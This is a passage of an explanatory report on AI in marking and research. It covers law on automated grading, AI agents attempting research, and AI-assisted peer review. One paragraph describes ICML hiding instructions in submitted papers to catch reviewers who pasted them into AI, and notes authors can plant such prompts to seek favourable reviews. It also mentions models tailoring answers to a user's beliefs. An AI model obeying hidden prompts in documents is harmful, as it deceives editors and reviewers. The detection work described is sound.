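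It is uncertain when students can start using Article 86. Its start date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The Omnibus did not change that date, but it did postpone the article that defines which systems are high-risk. A university could therefore argue that no marking tool is legally high-risk until December 2027. A student could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted it to start later.

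### The UK's new rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. UK organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone in most cases, if they tell people about the decisions and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or political opinions, which students sometimes include in reflective essays.

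Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In judging this, organisations must consider how far they relied on profiling, and ministers can make more detailed rules. If a lecturer's check isn't meaningful, the AI mark may still be lawful, but the student is entitled to the safeguards. A university that wrongly assumes its checks are meaningful may not have told students about them.

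The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* that reviewers should have the authority and competence to reject a recommendation. They should weigh up the recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and consider all the available information and other relevant factors. The ICO placed this guidance under review when the Act passed. UK courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it.

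### Ofqual and the 2020 grades

Ofqual regulates school examinations and vocational qualifications in England. Its rules bind awarding organisations, such as exam boards, but not universities awarding their own degrees. According to FE News, AI cannot be the sole marker of a qualification that Ofqual regulates. In a policy paper updated in July 2026, Ofqual lists five objectives for AI: fairness for students, valid qualifications, security, public confidence and room for innovation.

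*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026) examines ways of combining AI with human markers and methods for judging whether the marks are valid. It is a working paper rather than a set of rules, despite its title, so a student could not enforce it, though a university could draw on it. In *Using AI in marking* (2026), Ofqual presents the paper as current thinking meant to encourage debate.

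Ofqual's caution follows its experience in 2020, when the pandemic stopped school exams. Its replacement was a statistical formula, with no generative AI:

1. Teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject.
2. The formula estimated how many of each grade the school should receive, using its results in previous years and adjusting for how well the current students had done in earlier exams.
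3. It gave out those grades in rank order.

If the formula allowed a school one A* in history, the student ranked second could not get one, however good she was. Independent schools benefited because very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be more generous. Almost 40% of A-level grades in England were lower than teachers had predicted. After protests, Ofqual and the government abandoned the calculated grades four days after results day, and students received the teacher's grade if it was higher.

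Ofqual had maintained that this was not automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part. Teachers supplied the rankings, but they could not correct a student's grade once the formula had produced it. An organisation can therefore claim that people were involved in a process even if they were not involved at the stage where the student needed them.

The Office for Students, which regulates higher education in England, requires universities to assess students effectively, with valid and reliable assessments, as a condition of registration. This condition applies whether people or software do the marking, but it does not specify how many essays a person must read.

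### Does an AI mark count as academic judgement?

Students in England and Wales can take unresolved complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from considering the parts of a complaint that relate to "matters of academic judgment". The ombudsmen in Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar limits, and courts are also reluctant to decide what mark an essay deserves.

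The OIA's guidance defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and gives marks as an example. Not every decision an academic makes meets this definition. The OIA can examine whether a university followed its procedures, got the facts right and acted without bias.

A university could argue that the value of a history essay is a matter of academic judgement whether a person or a machine assessed it, and the Act's use of the word "matters" gives this some support. The student could answer that reviewers defer to academics because of their expertise, so they have no reason to defer when no academic used that expertise to assess the essay. The student's argument fits the purpose of the rule better, but no published ruling appears to have settled the question.

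She may not need to win that argument. The OIA could consider whether the lecturer read her essay, which is a question of fact, and whether the university's rules required him to. It could do this without deciding what the essay was worth, and could recommend that someone mark it again.

### The United States and Australia

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. A federal law lets students inspect their education records and seek corrections, but not contest whether they deserved a grade. Courts usually defer to universities, but the Supreme Court said in *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985) that judges may intervene if a decision departs so far from academic norms that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". A student at a public university could try to use this exception to challenge a mark that no person had considered.

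California has the most specific definition of human involvement. From January 2027, its privacy regulations on automated decisions will count a person as involved only if they can interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. The rules cover decisions about educational opportunities, but they apply to businesses, so they generally don't cover public and non-profit universities.

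In Australia, new privacy rules will require many organisations to describe significant automated decisions in their privacy policies from December 2026, but most public universities come under state privacy laws instead. The National Student Ombudsman can investigate how a university handled a case but not the academic merit of a student's work. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a federal court held that a computer-generated tax letter was not a legal decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. That case was about tax, but the same reasoning might mean that a mark no person has considered is not a legal decision either.

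### A mark approved in 30 seconds

If the tool proposes a mark of 64 for the famine essay and the lecturer approves it after 30 seconds, he has had time to read about 125 of the essay's 2,000 words, at 250 words a minute. At that pace, he could approve all ninety essays in 45 minutes. The table separates law, guidance, and questions that courts and regulators have yet to answer.

| Rules | Law | Guidance | Untested |
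|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | From December 2027, systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes are high-risk unless exempt, and overseers need competence, training, authority and support | A tool that proposes marks counting towards a result is high-risk | Whether 30 seconds can be adequate oversight |
| GDPR | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing need an exception | A token check does not count as human involvement | Whether the SCHUFA ruling covers marks, and whether one mark is significant enough |
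| UK data law | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement need safeguards | Reviewers should weigh up the recommendation and consider all the information | How much of an essay a marker must read |
| UK complaints | The OIA cannot review academic judgement | Academic judgement requires a matter on which expert opinion is essential | Whether a mark for an unread essay qualifies |

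The university's best defence is that the lecturer is an expert who was free to change the mark. This shows he had the authority and competence to change it, but under the European and UK guidance he should also consider the work, which he could hardly do in 30 seconds. The defence would be stronger if he had read the essay the week before and was only entering a mark he had already decided. The logged time is therefore evidence about whether he used his judgement, but not proof that he didn't.

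In England, the history student's simplest complaint would be that the university broke its own rules. If those rules require a subject expert to read the work, as Exeter's do, she doesn't have to prove that 64 was wrong or that data protection law covers her mark. She first has to find out what happened, and can ask the university for her personal data, which probably includes the suggested mark and may include the time of approval, if the university recorded them.

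## Which research decisions must stay with researchers?

The evidence so far suggests that researchers should decide which question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it and what the results show, and that they should judge one another's work themselves. Current rules let AI do much of the work of research but hold people responsible for all of it. Publishing an unchecked analysis may do wider harm than approving a student's mark without reading the essay, because other researchers may build on the errors for years.

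Suppose the history lecturer and his doctoral student want to find out whether grain exports made the famine worse. An AI agent could search the literature, transcribe parish burial records, choose a statistical method, run it and draft the paper. They have to decide how much of this work to hand over.

### What the rules allow at each stage

The European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) cover the whole research project. *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) describes the latest update, in May 2026, as "limited and technical". Under the guidelines, researchers may use AI for basic editing without declaring it, but should disclose substantial uses, which can include reviewing the literature, finding research gaps, developing hypotheses and interpreting data.

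In January, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) announced a new section on AI in its recommendations for medical journals. The table combines the ICMJE's recommendations with the Commission's guidelines.

| Stage | What the rules allow | What the researcher still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | AI may suggest gaps and hypotheses, with disclosure | Whether the question is worth the time |
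| Reading the literature | AI may search and summarise; researchers check references and summaries | Which earlier findings to trust |
| Choosing and running methods | AI may collect and analyse data; the methods section describes how | What evidence would count for or against the idea |
| Interpreting results | AI may help, with disclosure | Whether the results support the claim |
| Authorship | AI cannot be an author | Who can answer for each part |
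| Reviewing papers | ICMJE: only as the journal allows; Commission: no substantial use | Whether the work is sound and matters |
| Reviewing grants | Commission: no role in assessing scientific content | Which projects deserve the money |

These rules are strictest about judging other people's work. Researchers may even take their question from a chatbot if they disclose it. The Commission warns that models may match their answers to what the user seems to believe. If the lecturer mentions that he suspects the exports, he may get a persuasive case against the exports and little about the harvest. The Commission also warns that a reference can be real while the AI's summary of it is wrong, so checking that the cited papers exist is not enough.

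### Two research questions given to agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents handle an entire research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data no longer resemble a model's training data. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

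Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

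The agents failed at judgement. Their first ideas resembled those of the original teams, but they dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

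Both agents also received useful criticism and used it badly. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

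Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had reasons to be harsh, since they knew that AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers, and were co-authors of the study. No one tested what a person could have done in six days. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way when run on one of the questions, so the result does not depend on a single product. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

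### AI results that experts accepted

AI-written papers have passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. The makers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold before they withdrew it as agreed. The company Intology reported that a leading language-processing conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

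Acceptance is weak evidence of quality because it depends partly on luck. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those accepted. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger for tasks whose results can be checked without a reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train a stronger one. Both tasks have a score, so an agent can try many variations and keep what works.

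The programming language Lean lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof, but it can't confirm that the proof establishes what people wanted to prove. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and a system called Aristotle solved problem 728 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a proof in Lean. Mathematicians accepted the proof, and one of them, Nat Sothanaphan, rewrote it in ordinary mathematics so that people could follow it. However, the problem's original wording was flawed, and people had to work out what Erdős had meant.

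The famine project has no such check. The agent could find the statistical model that fits the burial records best, but a good fit does not show that exports caused deaths. There is therefore a much better case for letting agents do the engineering than for letting them decide what it has shown.

### Who can sign the paper

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* requires each author to meet four criteria:

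- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically for important content
- final approval of the published version
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity

An AI agent can't qualify as an author, even if it does more of the research than anyone else, because it can't be responsible for the result. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. COPE holds authors fully responsible even for the parts that AI produced. The American Mathematical Society has adopted this position in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

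The criteria are less specific about how much a human author must understand. If the lecturer thought of the question, read the agent's draft critically, approved it and agreed to answer for it, he could claim to meet all four, even if he couldn't explain the statistics. Authors have long relied on co-authors for work they couldn't explain themselves. ICMJE expects them to know which co-author is responsible for which part and to trust that person's work, so a historian can refer a question about the statistics to the statistician. If an agent did the statistics, no co-author can fill that role unless somebody on the team understands them well enough to answer for them. If nobody does, the team should find a statistician who will.

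Excluding AI from authorship could mislead readers about who did the work, so ICMJE relies on disclosure to prevent this. It says authors should report AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, and AI used for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to disclose AI use can count as misconduct.

The European Commission cites research by Li and colleagues (2024) showing that readers may rate writing lower when they know AI helped with it, and it asks institutions to make it safe for authors to disclose AI use. A specific disclosure may do less harm than a vague one. Readers can judge how far to trust the data if a paper says "An agent transcribed the records, and we checked 100 of them", whereas "we used AI" only makes them suspicious.

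### AI advice to reviewers at ICLR 2025

Peer review is the only close reading most papers get before publication, and AI conferences are short of reviewers. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rose by 61% in 2025. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could improve the reviews written by human reviewers at ICLR.

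About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system checked it for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks, and sent the reviewer private suggestions. For example, if a reviewer had complained that an assumption was too strong, a suggestion might prompt them to say when the assumption would fail. The system did not suggest new criticisms or change the review, and reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

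The researchers randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for this feedback. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because the system sent no feedback to some selected reviewers whose reviews were already good. Among all those selected, at least 22% updated their reviews, which is still a large effect.

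How much the reviews improved is less certain. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. But the sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted most of the suggestions. The revised reviews also tended to be longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research in which length biased people's ratings of reviews. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers in the feedback group and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

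This system left the judgement with the reviewer, who had read the paper and formed a view before seeing any suggestion. The same order protects markers from anchoring.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

The AAAI conference, another large AI meeting, went further for its 2026 edition. The organisers gave all 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system produced the reviews in less than a day for under $1 each, and OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and the organisers did not reduce the number of human reviewers.

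In a voluntary survey, participants rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead in finding technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to contain errors of their own and to overstate minor issues. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance.

The pattern was similar when researchers had a model insert 783 errors into published papers. The review system found 64% of them overall, with 76% of the errors that affected correctness but only 45% of those that affected the paper's significance. Another model judged whether each review had caught the error, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

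The survey has weaknesses too. People chose whether to answer, they knew which reviews came from AI, and the team that built the system also evaluated it. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, perhaps because an AI review couldn't recommend rejecting their papers.

Among reviewers and senior committee members, 13.8% reported that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. They may have learned of a real flaw or given too much weight to a confidently stated mistake. The pilot cannot show which, or whether the AI reviews led to better decisions, because every paper got one, leaving no comparison group.

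### When AI replaces the reviewer

At ICLR 2025 and AAAI, AI supplemented reviews that people still wrote. When a reviewer instead uploads a paper to a chatbot and submits the output, the editor has one fewer expert opinion than it appears. If two reviewers of the same paper use the same model, the editor may also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

AI use in peer review is already common. In November 2025, Pangram, which makes an AI detector, estimated that AI had written 21% of roughly 76,000 ICLR 2026 reviews in full. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate, not directly comparable, that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 had used AI for writing help. According to a January 2026 Nature headline cited by Biswas and colleagues, more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance.

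Pangram's detector, like others, can't distinguish a reviewer who never opened the paper from one who read it, made detailed notes and asked a chatbot to write them up. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1% of human reviews, about 600 reviews in the total would be false alarms. The total is therefore more useful as a warning to a conference than as evidence against a particular reviewer.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found stronger evidence in 2026. It hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, telling any AI model to include certain phrases that a person would be very unlikely to use by chance. The organisers found hundreds of reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but whose reviews contained the phrases, and rejected almost 500 papers linked to those reviewers.

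This method catches only reviewers who upload the file and paste in the answer without reading it closely. The penalty also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong. But it enforced an explicit promise by reviewers, which is fairer than punishing people for their writing style. Authors can use the same method to ask for a favourable review, and the Commission now warns funders about hidden prompts in grant applications.

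Policies differ on how much help a reviewer may have. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers* leaves the choice to journals, but reviewers must follow the journal's policy or ask permission, keep the manuscript confidential and disclose their use of AI. The Commission lets reviewers use AI to look up background or clarify a concept, but advises against using it to draft a report or understand the main elements of a paper. The advice about understanding seems too strict for a reviewer who has read the paper and wants a secure tool to explain a difficult passage. It makes more sense for one who couldn't understand the paper without AI, because that reviewer can't tell whether the explanation is right and should decline the invitation.

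Journals could allow AI help while protecting reviewers' judgement by asking them for a short verdict, with reasons, before they use any AI. Journals could also treat an AI review as an addition to the human reviews they require, as AAAI did.

### Grant applications

Funders are generally stricter. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned generative AI from its peer review in June 2023, as Editage's *The ICMJE recommendations on AI* notes. In a policy published in September 2024, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, told its assessors not to use generative AI. The Commission lets funders use AI to improve internal processes, but not to assess a project's scientific content.

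Confidentiality is one reason to keep grant review with researchers, since a reviewer who uploads a proposal to an AI tool may expose unpublished ideas. A funder could solve this by running its own secure system, as the Commission recommends to research organisations, but that would not make AI a better judge of proposals. Unlike a reviewer of a finished paper, a grant reviewer has no results to check and must decide which unanswered question deserves the money. AAAI's reviewers and Kirgis's experts found AI weakest at this kind of decision.

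Applicants have more freedom, but the Commission wants them to declare substantial use of AI in preparing an application and to explain its role in the proposed research. NIH goes further. Since September 2025, it has not counted applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas, and it has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. The limit is easier to enforce, and it also helps with reviewers' workload, which disclosure can't do because honestly labelled applications still take time to review.

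### Answering for a result one did not derive

No researcher can personally repeat every step behind a paper, and the rules do not expect it. But an author who relies on an agent should understand the choices that could have changed the conclusion. In the famine project, the lecturer or the student should be able to explain:

- how the agent turned burial records into death rates, and what it did about parishes with missing records
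- why it was fair to compare districts that exported grain with those that didn't, since fertile districts may have exported more and also had more food left
- what result would have counted against their theory, preferably written down before the agent ran the analysis
- why the evidence supports their conclusion and not a broader one

Researchers need to test what an AI agent's code produces, even if they don't understand every line. Suppose an agent transcribed 2,000 records and a student compares 100 random ones with the originals. If she finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the records are wrong, which still allows almost 60 errors. Scattered errors would matter little, but errors that all came from the districts with the most exports could create a false result, so she should also check some records from those districts.

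This kind of understanding would have exposed the worst mistake in the second agent's paper. The AI reviewer had noted that six failed statistics did not prove the general claim, but someone still had to recognise that this objection, unlike a missing reference, was fatal.

Most research cannot be checked completely, so researchers also have to understand what they publish. Requiring that they could have derived it themselves would rule out much existing teamwork, and would have excluded the Erdős proof until someone had worked through it. A reliable check may be enough for a verified proof, but only if a person has confirmed that the proof answers the right question.

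### How doctoral students learn to judge research

Doctoral students have traditionally learned this judgement by doing the work that agents now do well. A student who transcribes burial records by hand may notice that one priest stopped recording infants in the worst year. She would then know that the recorded death rate for that parish is too low, which she might never suspect from a clean spreadsheet. As with marking, though, she probably learns little from the thousandth record.

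The Commission asks research organisations to train people at all career levels, especially in verifying AI output, but general AI training can't replace knowledge of the subject. There is little direct evidence about doctoral students, so supervisors have to adapt findings from other groups.

The lecturer could have his student transcribe and analyse one district without AI before an agent does the rest. She would have her own result to compare with the agent's, and would know where the records are hard to read. Before seeing the full analysis, she could write down what she expects and what would change her mind. If the agent's result surprises her, she would have a reason to check whether it is a discovery or a mistake.

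Students also need practice deciding which flaws matter. Some respondents to the AAAI survey feared that relying on AI would gradually weaken people's reviewing skills. A student could write her own review of a paper, then read an AI review and explain to her supervisor which of its points she would send to the authors. Kirgis and colleagues have released their experts' reviews, so a research group in that field could have students assess the agents' work before reading why the experts rejected it.

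Choosing a research question is harder to practise because a student may not learn for years whether she chose well. Supervisors can help by asking her to propose several questions, drop most of them and defend the one she keeps. An AI agent can add to the list, but if it also decides which questions to drop, she misses the practice she most needs. Her doctoral examiners can ask which approaches she abandoned and why, and she can answer properly only if she made those decisions herself.
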